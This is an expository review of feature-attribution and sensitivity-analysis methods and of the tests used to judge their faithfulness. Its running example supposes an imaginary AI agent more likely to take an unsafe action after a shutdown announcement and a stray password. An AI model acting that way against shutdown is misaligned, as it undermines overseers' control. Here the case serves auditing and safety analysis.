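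0.02 + 0.06C + 0.80AB(1 − D).

The announcement, the password and the ban each change the score by 0.80 in a quarter of the combinations of the other facts. If each fact is present half the time, all three have a μ* of 0.20, a first-order index of 0.14 and a total index of 0.56. A team that read the ranking as a list of causes might delete the ban.

The Shapley values for the scenario with all four facts are 0.13 each for the announcement and the password, 0.06 for time pressure and −0.27 for the ban. They sum to 0.06, the small rise from 2% to 8%. The positive values for the announcement and the password show that both are dangerous, although the agent mostly behaves well in this scenario. Removing either one alone would not show this, because the ban already blocks their joint effect. The signed total index of Fel, Cadène and colleagues takes its sign from removing one feature of the original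 input, so it can't give either of them a sign here.

A user of Morris screening can solve this more simply by also reporting μ, which is +0.20 for the announcement and −0.20 for the ban. The lack of a sign in μ* is therefore a reason not to report it alone, but only a weak reason to prefer Shapley values to Morris screening.

Borgonovo and colleagues found the same problem in a neural network that predicts medical insurance premiums from ten features, using data on 986 people. For policyholders under 30, both signed Shapley values and a squared version ranked age as the most important feature. Only the signed values showed that age lowered predicted premiums for this group and raised them for people over 50. Averaging the signed values over everyone would partly cancel these effects, and averaging their absolute values would again lose the direction.

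### The measures side by side

The table gives each measure's value for either feature of each test function. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value explain the input with both features present, relative to a baseline with both absent. The Sobol indices, the Shapley effect and μ* are calculated assuming that each feature is present half the time.

| Measure | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
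| Plain gradient, both absent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient, both present | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| First-order index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total index | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| μ* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Only the plain gradient distinguishes AND from OR, and it can do so only by giving zero to both features of one of them. The total index, the Shapley effect and μ* are the only measures here that are above zero for all three functions.

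## Have they given more faithful attributions in experiments?

The results are mixed. SensX, which adapts Morris screening to single inputs, has done better than Integrated Gradients and a common Shapley method on a synthetic test where the right answer is known. Sobol indices have come close to the best gradient method on image classifiers, but on text they did worse than the much simpler method of deleting one word at a time. Few of these experiments isolate interactions, so it is often unclear why one method did better.

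### How SensX explains one input

The procedure in Aggarwal and colleagues' 2025 preprint starts from a box that gives each feature a range of allowed values. In their experiments, this was the smallest box that contained the training data. The neighbourhood of the input *x* contains every point that can be reached by moving each feature by up to a fraction δ of its range in either direction, without leaving the box. It grows from *x* alone at δ = 0 to the whole box at δ = 1.

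To choose δ, the program tries 50 values between 0.02 and 1. For each one, it draws 1,000 random points from the neighbourhood and records their median score. The median typically changes as the neighbourhood widens and then levels off, and SensX uses the width at which it levels off. If the median is level from the start, the method doesn't apply. For one photograph, the smile classifier's median confidence began to change only when δ exceeded 0.2. For an eyeglasses classifier, the threshold was 0.5.

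SensX then draws a random endpoint *e* from the chosen neighbourhood and walks to it from *x*. It visits the features in random order and changes each one from its value in *x* to its value in *e*. Each step yields an elementary effect,

|*f*(after) − *f*(before)| / |*eᵢ* − *xᵢ*|,

and the SensX value of feature *i* is the average over many walks. This is a version of μ* in which every trajectory starts at the input under study and the steps vary in length.

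All walks share their first run, so *n* walks through *d* features take *nd* + 1 runs. With the default settings, the search for δ takes another 50,000 runs, about a third as many as a single walk takes for a photograph with 150,528 features. But for a prompt of 30 sentences, 100 walks take 3,001 runs, so the search would take about 17 times as many runs as the attribution.

### What remains when SensX drops the absolute value

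Without the absolute value and the division by step size, SensX would estimate a Shapley value with its sign reversed. To see this, take one endpoint *e* and one walk. The step that changes feature *i* now contributes *f*(after) − *f*(before). Read backwards, the same walk starts at *e* and restores the features of *x* one at a time. The step for feature *i* then contributes *f*(before) − *f*(after), which is what feature *i* adds to the features already restored. A random order read backwards is still a random order, with every order equally likely. The average over all orders is therefore

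mean of [*f*(after) − *f*(before)] = −φ*ᵢ*,

where φ*ᵢ* is the Shapley value of feature *i* for the input *x* with *e* as the baseline. Averaging over endpoints as well gives the Shapley value in which random draws from the neighbourhood replace the missing features.

The absolute value matters when a feature's effects change sign. The table compares the two quantities for walks from an input with every feature present to an endpoint with every feature absent.

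| Function | Shapley value of each feature | SensX value of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 |
| Odd number of three | 1/3 | 1 |

In XOR, the first change raises the score by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. These changes cancel in the Shapley value but not in SensX. However, SensX values, like μ*, have no sign, and they don't add up to the change in the score.

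Random endpoints have another advantage, which SensX shares with Shapley values that use a random background. Suppose the imaginary agent has received the shutdown announcement but has no password. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values relative to the empty scenario both attribute zero to the announcement. If the endpoints of the walks contain each fact half the time, some walks add the password while the announcement is still present. The average effect of a fact, over the walks that change it, is 0.60 for the password and 0.20 for the announcement, so the investigator learns of a danger absent from the original scenario.

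The division by step size is harder to justify. Suppose two features each add 1 to the score once they have moved far enough from *x*, the first after 1% of its range and the second after 50%. If the endpoints are uniform over the range, the average change in the score is 0.99 for the first and 0.50 for the second. After the division, the averages are 4.6 and 0.69. SensX therefore gives extra weight to features with a threshold close to the input. The result also depends on units, since measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its attribution by 100. Morris avoided this by rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1. Units don't matter for pixels, which all have the same scale, but they would for a model that takes both a person's age and their income.

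### Where SensX has done better

The published version of *SensX* compares the method with Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the scores of partly masked inputs. Aggarwal and colleagues used a synthetic benchmark in which the relevant features differ from input to input. They report that the two features SensX ranked highest were both relevant for 95% of inputs (its top-2 accuracy), compared with 58% for the best variant of KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients.

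The 2025 preprint describes a data set of this kind, called "switch". Each example has ten numbers. The label depends on the first four if the tenth comes from a distribution centred on +3, and on the fifth to eighth if it comes from one centred on −3. Five features are therefore relevant to each example, and a random ranking would have a top-2 accuracy of 22%. These features determine the labels, but a trained network could in principle have learned to use others. Tests on such data are still the best kind of evidence for faithfulness, because they do not depend on how a picture looks or on the effect of erasing parts of it.

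It does not show that the Morris-style average caused the improvement. Aggarwal and colleagues object that KernelSHAP needs a reference input or a background distribution, and that the choice can change its attributions substantially. But the SensX neighbourhood is also a background distribution, chosen by a fixed rule, and that rule may have caused the improvement. An investigator could test this by computing both attributions from the same walks in the same neighbourhood, averaging the signed changes to get Shapley values and the absolute slopes to get SensX values.

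The preprint's figures, which come from an earlier comparison with SHAP alone, suggest that interactions were not the whole reason. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on four synthetic data sets and explained 1,000 inputs from each, repeating the analysis with 100 random seeds. Median accuracy improved most on the switch data, by up to 52%, and on data whose labels depend on a sum of four separate functions, by up to 20%. That sum contains no interactions, so interactions could arise only when the network converts it into a probability. The preprint does not list a large improvement on another of the data sets, a version of XOR in which the label depends on the product of two numbers. This fits the theory, because Shapley values cancel for XOR when the baseline has both features absent, but give each feature half of the product when the background is random and centred on zero.

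SensX was also 21 to 158 times faster than SHAP in these tests, measured by computing time on a graphics processor, which can do many runs at once. The researchers tried settings of up to 15,000 walks, which for ten features means 150,001 runs per input. Someone who pays a company for each query would care more about the number of runs than the computing time.

### Pictures, cells and a chain of models

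In the second published test, Aggarwal and colleagues used SensX to explain a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The image had over 150,000 features, too many for KernelSHAP. They report that SensX gave spatially coherent maps, while Integrated Gradients highlighted details unrelated to the task. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic benchmark, because a map can be plausible without being faithful.

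In the preprint, SensX also revealed a more interesting, regular pattern within the 16-by-16 patches. Pixels at the edges and centres of the patches had higher values than their neighbours, which suggests that the network's architecture makes it more sensitive there. Nobody looking for a plausible map of a smile would have expected this pattern, and a method that scored whole regions could not have revealed it.

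The preprint also tested the effect of altering the highest-ranked features. For one photograph, altering the top 1,514 features, or 1%, brought the smile classifier's median confidence below 50%. For the eyeglasses classifier, it took 38,579, or 26%. Confidence was lowest when some features were still unaltered, so altering those must have raised it again. SensX values have no sign, so this effect is hard to see from them. SensX took up to seven minutes per walk for such a picture and used at most 10 gigabytes of memory, whereas SHAP would have needed at least 33 terabytes.

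The third test used classifiers that identify a cell's type from its gene activity. Aggarwal and colleagues perturbed increasing numbers of the top-ranked genes and measured the area under the resulting curve of scores. SensX had the lowest area of the methods they compared. Like the deletion score, this area is lower when perturbing the top-ranked features makes the score fall quickly. The area also resembles the quantity that SensX estimates, so a method that learns from random perturbations has an advantage if the test uses similar ones.

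Neither rival could be used in the last test, because the system combined several models to analyse gene activity across a slice of tissue, and gradients could not pass through the whole system. According to SensX, the system relied on a grid left over from preparing the images and favoured lightly stained regions. An audit should find faults like these, and for systems like this one the practical alternative to SensX is another black-box method.

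### Sobol indices on image classifiers

The main experiments with Sobol indices are in an older paper, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), which tested the masks of 11 by 11 cells on image classifiers of the 2010s, with 3,936 runs per picture. One test was the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box people drew around the object. On the Pascal VOC photographs with the VGG16 network, the signed Sobol variant scored 89.8%, the best method with access to the network's internals scored 88.0%, and the plain gradient scored 76.3%. Always pointing at the centre of the picture would have scored 69.6%. With ResNet50, a method that uses the internals came first on both sets of photographs, by about one percentage point.

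The signed variant did better than the unsigned one in most of these comparisons. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is because the photographs often contain several objects. If a picture shows a dog beside a bicycle, covering the dog may change the score for "bicycle" more than covering any part of the bicycle, and the unsigned index would then be highest for the dog.

The pointing game measures agreement with people, so it can penalise a faithful attribution when the network relies on the wrong part of the picture. To measure faithfulness, Fel and colleagues used deletion scores on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, turning pixels grey in order of importance and tracking how fast the network's confidence fell. These scores also have weaknesses, partly because the half-erased pictures are unlike anything in the training data. The table gives the results for four networks, and lower is better. RISE,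 an earlier black-box method, averages random masks, weighted by the network's score for each masked picture.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Plain gradient | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Signed total index | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
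| First-order Sobol index | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| Random pixels | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The total index beat Integrated Gradients on one network, by 0.002, and lost on the other three, by 0.013 or 0.014. On EfficientNet, its improvement over random deletion was about 60% of that of Integrated Gradients. It beat the plain gradient and RISE on every network. This is a good result for someone without access to the gradients, since it comes close to what a developer could achieve with them, but it gives developers little reason to switch.

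Resolution may explain some of the gap. Integrated Gradients ranks individual pixels, while the Sobol method can rank only 121 regions, and a finer ranking can score better in a test that deletes pixels. But the Sobol method takes more computation than the gradient methods. In the pointing-game test, an explanation took 6.4 seconds with Sobol indices and 13.2 with RISE, but 0.015 with Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the network's internal activity. Integrated Gradients needed 80 gradient evaluations per picture in the deletion test. Halving the Sobol runs to 1,968 barely changed the score on ResNet50V2 (from 0.121 to 0.123), but cutting them to 492 raised it to 0.151.

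### Did interactions make the difference?

The total index scored better than the first-order index on all four networks in the table, for example 0.121 against 0.170 on ResNet50V2, although both come from the same masks. Fel and colleagues argue that this gap shows the value of measuring interactions.

Sampling error is another possible explanation. With *N* = 32, each index is estimated from 32 comparisons of scores. The two masks in each comparison differ only in the region being measured for the total index, but in the 120 other regions for the first-order index, which makes the region's own effect much harder to detect. If the changes in the score are roughly normally distributed, a region with a total index of 0.02 has an error of about 0.005 in that index. The error in its first-order index is about 0.05, counting only the part that can change its rank. Because the 121 first-order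 indices can sum to at most 1, they average no more than about 0.008, so much of their ranking could be noise.

On EfficientNet and MobileNetV2, the first-order ranking did slightly worse than deleting random pixels, which fits this explanation. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because scattered grey pixels may degrade an image faster than whole grey regions do. More runs would separate the two explanations, because increasing *N* reduces sampling error but not the contribution of interactions.

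A second comparison, between Occlusion and RISE, is only weak evidence for the importance of interactions. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time, while RISE covers about half the regions at once and scored much better. But Occlusion scored 0.350 on ResNet50V2, far worse than the 0.235 for random pixels. Ignoring interactions would make a ranking less informative, but it is not obvious why it would make the ranking so much worse than random.

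Later work on a related method also casts doubt on the argument. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) replaced variance with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. Its masks cover each region of a picture at random half the time. For each region, HSIC then compares the distribution of scores from masks that show the region with the distribution from masks that hide it. The more the two distributions differ, the more important the region is.

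HSIC uses the same set of masks for every region, so it doesn't need the separate copies that make the Sobol design slow. Novello and colleagues report that HSIC is up to eight times faster than the best earlier black-box methods and equally faithful on ImageNet. They also applied it to a system that locates objects in photographs.

HSIC is closer to a first-order index than to a total index. If it compared only the mean scores with a region present and absent, it would rank regions exactly as the first-order index does. Because it compares whole distributions, it also detects other effects, such as a region making the score more variable without changing its mean. But in XOR, the score is 0 half the time and 1 half the time whether A is present or absent, so the two distributions are identical. The same is true of B, so HSIC is zero for both features.

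Novello and colleagues measured interactions separately. With a suitable kernel, the function that measures how similar two masks are, HSIC splits into single-region and interaction terms much as variance does. The interaction of two regions is the HSIC of the pair minus the HSIC of each, and it can be estimated from the same masks. In one image, a puma's whiskers mattered only in combination with other regions.

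A measure that mostly leaves out interactions ranked regions of ImageNet pictures about as well as the total Sobol index did, which suggests that interactions were not essential for this ranking. Most likely, most regions that matter in these pictures also have some average effect of their own, so a precise measure of that effect ranks them well. Such a measure would not rank inputs well for a behaviour that resembles XOR.

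### Deleting words

For text, Fel and colleagues used 1,000 film reviews and two sentiment classifiers, BERT (a small language model by current standards) and an LSTM (an older type of network). They deleted up to 20 words from each review in order of importance and tracked the fall in the score.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Signed total Sobol index | 0.598 | 0.461 |
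| Total Sobol index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient method | 0.682 | 0.529 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.689 | 0.538 |

Both Sobol variants beat all the gradient methods, though the unsigned total index did so only narrowly on the LSTM. Single-word removal, the simplest method, beat them all. On BERT, the lack of a sign accounts for about half of the gap between single-word removal and the total index. Deleting a harsh word from a favourable review raises the score for "positive", but the unsigned index can still rank that word near the top.

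Fel and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the masks, which delete half the words on average and so often remove the ones that determine the verdict. When they deleted only 5% of the words, the score on BERT improved to 0.527, about the same as single-word removal. In a 20-word text, such a mask deletes one word on average, and the chance that it keeps every word other than a given one is 38%. The improvement thus came from making the Sobol method more like single-word removal. With *N* = 32, the Sobol design for 20 words takes 704 runs, while removing each word in turn takes 21.

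The test favours attributions that measure the effects of small changes. It starts from the full review and removes words one after another, so the early scores depend on each word's effect when nearly all the others are present. An attribution that averages over texts with half their words missing measures something else. The effect of small changes is the right thing to measure for a user who wants to know which short edit would reverse a classifier's prediction, but the test result is less informative for an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves across very different prompts.

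Fel and colleagues expected interactions to be more useful in tasks harder than sentiment classification. Software now exists to test this on models that generate text. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that offers Sobol indices alongside KernelSHAP, one-at-a-time removal and LIME, which fits a simple model to the scores of perturbed inputs. It also has six gradient methods, and users can compute deletion scores for any of these methods. The features can be words, sentences or tokens (the pieces into which a language model splits text).

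Poché and colleagues checked their code on hand-built models whose correct explanations they knew. This tests the software, but not how well each method works on real models. They say an attribution typically takes 10 to 100 model runs. For a 20-word text, 100 runs would allow a Sobol design with *N* = 4. On ResNet50V2, *N* = 4 gave the clearly worse score of 0.151.

### Tests that leave interactions out

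Some comparisons of sensitivity methods seem to support Morris screening but cannot show whether it handles interactions. van Stein and colleagues compared a wide range of global methods, including Morris screening, Sobol indices and several rivals, for different sample sizes and numbers of inputs. They measured accuracy on randomly generated linear functions. In such a function,

*f* = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a_dx_d*,

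every elementary effect of input *i* equals *aᵢ*. Its μ* is therefore the absolute value of *aᵢ* and its σ is zero. If the inputs have equal variances, its first-order and total indices are both *aᵢ*² divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients. All these measures give the same ranking, and so does the size of the gradient at any single point. The test shows how well each method copes with few samples and many inputs, but a method that ignored interactions completely could get a perfect score.

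This weakens one argument for SensX. In the preprint, Aggarwal and colleagues chose Morris's method partly because van Stein and colleagues and Paleari and colleagues had found that it needed the least computation of the methods they tested, without a loss of accuracy. Paleari and colleagues used crop models, which do contain interactions, but neither study compared Morris screening with gradient attributions of a neural network.

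In *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study*, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) used several global methods to rank the 784 input pixels of a neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. They then measured how well the digits could still be classified from the highest-ranked pixels alone. Morris's μ* and σ and the total Sobol index gave the best results. With only the top 84 pixels, Morris screening performed best, using 50 trajectories, while some other methods used 1,000 samples. The average squared derivative, ν, gave inconsistent rankings.

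That last result favours finite steps over derivatives, at least for this network. But the comparison included no Shapley method and no gradient attribution for single inputs, such as Integrated Gradients. Digits are also an easy case because they sit in the centre of the picture, so any method that highlights the centre will look sensible.

The name "Morris" can also refer to different statistics. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression (2024)*, a benchmark that uses equations from physics, defines Morris sensitivity as μ, the mean of the signed elementary effects. This mean is zero for both features of XOR, so a poor result for it would not be evidence against μ*.

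### A cross-check on simulated patients

Sensitivity analysts have also begun to check Morris screening against Shapley values. Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, studied Pulse, a simulator of human physiology. They varied seven inputs, such as heart rate and the fraction of oxygen in inhaled air, for a healthy patient and three degrees of lung injury, each with a male and a female body. They used 20 trajectories for each of these eight cases, which took 1,280 runs in total. For a typical output, three inputs accounted for 93% of the sum of all seven μ* values.

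They cross-checked the three leading inputs for each output against Shapley values from a statistical model fitted to the same runs. This is a useful check on whether a ranking depends on the choice of measure, but it can't reveal a fault in the runs, because the fault would affect both measures.

Such faults were the larger problem here. Nanini and colleagues kept every run in their data set but flagged any that crashed, gave physiologically impossible values or failed to settle. Only 663 of the 1,280 runs had no flag, and the Morris indices use only elementary effects between two such runs. Half of the indices for leading inputs were therefore based on seven or fewer elementary effects, and nine were based on only one. When they repeated the analysis with a looser rule for excluding runs, the top input stayed the same in all 30 cases that could be compared, but the second and third places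 changed in 11.

In three of the eight cases, the strict rule also hid an important input, the inhaled oxygen fraction. Every one of its elementary effects involved at least one flagged run, so its μ* could not be computed. Under the looser rule, it was the most important input for blood oxygen level in all three cases. Similarly, an investigator studying an agent could miss the feature that causes errors by discarding every run that ended in one.

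### Do more faithful attributions help people?

A ranking can score well on deletion tests and still be of little help to its reader. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports experiments in which people used attribution methods to understand image classifiers. The methods were enough to expose biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. This finding is somewhat more credible because Fel was first author of the paper that introduced the Sobol attribution method and has proposed other attribution methods too.

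Fel considers two explanations. The classifiers may work so differently from people that no attribution map would make sense to a human. Or the maps may contain too little information, because they show which parts of the input affect the network's output but not what the network detects there. Reporting first-order and total Sobol indices side by side could provide a little more information than a single map. Deletion tests cannot measure the value of that extra information, because they use only one ranking.

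## Which inputs may be varied, and how can one tell which attribution is right?

Morris statistics and Sobol indices depend on both the model and the perturbation distribution, and changing only the distribution can change them greatly. The table shows this for AND and OR when each feature is present 50% or 90% of the time, independently of the other.

| Function | Feature present | First-order index of A | Second-order index of AB | Total index of A | μ* of A |
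|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| AND | 90% | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| OR | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| OR | 90% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

When each feature is present 90% of the time, AND looks almost like a sum of separate effects. Both features are missing only 1% of the time, and in all other cases AND equals A + B − 1, which has no interaction. Deleting a tenth of the words in a prompt will therefore reveal less of this kind of interaction than deleting half of them.

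The OR rows show that this sensitivity can be useful. AND and OR have the same indices at 50% but very different ones at 90%. Running the same design at two rates can therefore show whether a behaviour needs both conditions or only one, which a single run at 50% can't.

### Inputs the model would never meet

Varying features independently often produces unnatural inputs. If each word of a 20-word text is kept with probability one half, only about one masked version in 5,000 keeps 18 or more words, so nearly all the measurements come from unnatural text. Decker, Tresp and Buettner found in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the kinds of altered inputs that explanation methods use.

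Facts about a scenario are easier to vary than words, because an investigator can rewrite the prompt so that each version reads naturally. Some combinations of facts will still make no sense, such as an agent that has no access to e-mail but has received an e-mail about its shutdown.

Li and Ting (2025) argue in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* that an attribution is valid only if it uses unmodified data from the distribution on which the model operates. Shapley values estimated by mixing the values of different inputs do not meet this criterion. Sobol's design meets it when the features are independent, because swapping one column between two random samples then produces rows that follow the original distribution. If the features are dependent, the swap can create combinations that never occur.

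Li and Ting's own method scores each feature separately by comparing how typical its value is of the predicted class with how typical it is of the other classes. It needs no altered inputs, but it would give both features of XOR a score of zero, since each value is equally common in both classes. Li and Ting accept that altered inputs can be used to answer a different question, about the model's behaviour across the whole input space, but say that this question has limited practical use. That seems wrong for a safety audit, because an auditor also wants to know what a model would do in situations missing from the existing data.

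### When features depend on one another

Suppose the score is A + B, each feature is present half the time, and both are present or both absent in 90% of inputs. The variance of the score is 0.90. A and B contribute 0.25 each, and the remaining 0.40 comes from their tendency to occur together. This remainder belongs to neither feature alone, and it isn't an interaction, because the score is a sum.

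Learning A also reveals a lot about B, so A's first-order index is 0.90. Once B is known, little uncertainty about A remains, so A's total index is only 0.10. If A and B were independent, both indices would be 0.50, and A's total index could not be smaller than its first-order index.

Besides the baseline version of the functional ANOVA, Fumagalli and colleagues describe two versions that average over the features whose values are not fixed. The marginal version draws values for these features from all cases in the data, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match the fixed values. For an input with both A and B present, the three versions split the score of 2 as follows.

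| Version | Constant | A | B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, both absent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

The conditional version uses only realistic inputs, but it attributes an interaction to a score that has none. It can also credit a feature that the model ignores. If the score equals A, B still has a first-order index of 0.64, because B predicts A. The conditional version requires a model of how the features occur together. For text, this might be a second language model that fills the gaps with likely words, and the second model's errors would affect the attribution.

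The marginal version requires less knowledge, but it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that may be rare or impossible, which Fumagalli and colleagues call extrapolation. Extrapolation is sometimes useful. In the office where shutdown announcements and stray passwords never occur together, the conditional version attributes no effect on the imaginary agent to either. The marginal version combines them, which reveals the 0.80 rise in the probability of the unsafe action. The baseline version is the simplest to compute, but its results depend on a single reference input.

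Shapley effects avoid these strange totals. For A + B they are 0.50 each. But when the score is A alone, they are 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B, so B gets almost a third of the credit in a model that never uses it. B's total index is correctly zero. Shapley effects therefore share out the variance consistently, but a positive value doesn't prove that the model uses the feature.

Gao and Zhao (2024) extend Sobol indices to dependent inputs, but their method needs someone to supply a diagram of which inputs cause which others. Someone who writes a set of test scenarios might be able to draw one, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for the words of an ordinary text.

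An investigator who writes the scenarios can avoid the problem by deciding at random, independently for each fact, whether a scenario includes it. The variance then splits exactly among the facts and their interactions, but the indices describe the investigator's scenarios, not the ones the model is given in use.

### Does SensX avoid the choice?

In the published paper on SensX, Aggarwal and colleagues claim that the method needs neither training data nor arbitrary reference inputs. It does avoid a fixed baseline, but its random walks end at points drawn uniformly from a neighbourhood of the input. The attribution can therefore change with the limits chosen for each feature, the width chosen for the neighbourhood and the choice of a uniform distribution.

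The preprint takes the limits from the training data, so a single outlier can stretch the range. If nearly all values of a feature lie between 0 and 1 but one example has the value 10, 90% of uniform draws over the full range exceed 1.

Endpoints can be unusual even when the data are simple. Most of the preprint's synthetic data sets have ten independent standard normal features. The largest value of a feature among the 80,000 training examples is typically about 4.3. If the neighbourhood covers the full range, the squared distance of a random endpoint from the centre averages about 62, compared with 10 for the data. Most endpoints are then farther from the centre than any training example. SensX still ranked the features well on these data, so unusual inputs do not always make an attribution inaccurate.

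Aggarwal and colleagues defend perturbing features independently by saying that they aim to discover which relations between features the model has learned. This is a good reason to prefer something like the marginal version, but independent perturbations also produce unrealistic combinations of features. They acknowledge that uniform perturbations may not affect the score enough in some applications.

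The rule for choosing the width also has a weakness, because it tracks the median score. If each fact about the imaginary agent is present half the time, the announcement and the password occur together in a quarter of scenarios. The median probability of the unsafe action is then 8%, only six percentage points higher than in the ordinary situation. With the default tolerance of 0.1, this counts as no change, so SensX would not apply to the agent.

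### Why deletion scores can favour one method

A deletion test also has a perturbation distribution, because it must replace the deleted features with something. Consider the score 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the input (1, 5). Setting a feature to zero changes the score by 3 for *x*₁ and by 5 for *x*₂, the same values that Integrated Gradients gives with a zero baseline. If the test instead adds a random number between 0 and 1 to a feature, the average changes are 1.5 and 0.5. These don't depend on the features' original values, and the plain gradient (3 and 1) ranks the features correctly. Each method matches the test that perturbs inputs in the way the method assumes.

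Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that this happens for linear models in general. With zeros as replacements, the best methods include Integrated Gradients and RISE, while with added noise the plain gradient is among the best. They also scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and the ranking changed with the replacement. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed a region's information and kept the picture reasonably natural. When they filled the whole picture with a replacement, the network usually still confidently predicted some class. Two of the researchers, Thomas Fel and Rémi Cadène, had earlier relied on deletion scores to support the Sobol attribution method.

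Insertion tests, which add the highest-ranked pixels to an empty picture, gave more stable rankings. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, so the stability of these rankings is not evidence that they are accurate.

Some researchers now choose the replacement with this problem in mind. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average colour of the training pictures, so that the test doesn't share the black baseline often used with Integrated Gradients. This removes one unfair advantage but may give another to methods that mask regions with grey. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) instead optimises attributions directly for insertion and deletion scores. A good score then shows mainly that the optimisation worked, although the paper also checks the results with two kinds of perturbation.

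Other measures of faithfulness do not settle which attribution is right. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared many of them on eight data sets and concluded that they measure different things. One measure checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods with the completeness property pass this check automatically. Total indices and μ* would usually fail it, but only because they are not designed to add up to that change.

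### Repairing the tests

One early fix, called ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-ranked features throughout the data and retrains the model, so that inputs with gaps are no longer outside its training data. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained model can learn to use other features, so the test no longer concerns the original model. The retrained model can also infer the right answer from the shape of the gaps.

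*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with features removed at random, independently of any attribution. It then tests an attribution by removing a random sample of the highest-ranked features, never more than were removed during fine-tuning.

To check this, Zheng and colleagues took an attribution they assumed to be good and added increasing amounts of random noise to it, which gave six versions in a known order of quality. The table shows the rank correlations for a network trained on small photographs (CIFAR-100). A value of −1 means the test ordered all six versions correctly, and +1 means it ordered them backwards.

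| Test | Squared SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random partial removal | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR ranked the noisier attributions higher. Partial removal accounts for much of the improvement, and fine-tuning for the rest. On a set of film-review sentences, plain removal alone ranked the attributions correctly, so partial removal and fine-tuning may matter less for text.

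These results show that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, but not that it can choose fairly between different methods, such as Integrated Gradients and Sobol indices. Its random gaps resemble the masks of the Sobol method, which might give that method an advantage. F-Fidelity also requires fine-tuning, which is impossible for someone who can only query the model.

Language models have a further problem with "soft" tests, which keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that a method can do well simply by giving high scores. If one method gives words an average score of 0.8 and another 0.4, the first keeps twice as many words, so the model's output changes less. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to a power that makes the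 expected share of retained words the same for every method. With this correction, in experiments on Llama and Mistral models, their own gradient method did well when the test removed important words, but no method was best when the test kept only those words.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers who build the data themselves know which features matter, as with the synthetic data on which SensX did well. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) also uses synthetic data, with pictures of tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. It has one linear task and three nonlinear ones. In the XOR task, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes it, both shapes appear in every picture, and the class determines their signs.

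Some of the backgrounds contain suppressor variables, which carry no information about the class but help the model remove noise. Suppose one pixel contains signal plus noise and a second contains only that same noise. A good model uses both by subtracting the second from the first, but *XAI-TRIS* would count importance given to the second pixel as a false positive. The second pixel has the same μ* as the first if both are on the same scale. If the noise has ten times the variance of the signal, varying the pixels independently gives the second pixel a total index of 0.48.

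Whether this is an error depends on the definition of the right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the true label from those that influence the model's prediction. An explanation of the model's behaviour should identify the features that influence its prediction, so a poor score on suppressor variables would not count against Morris or Sobol methods.

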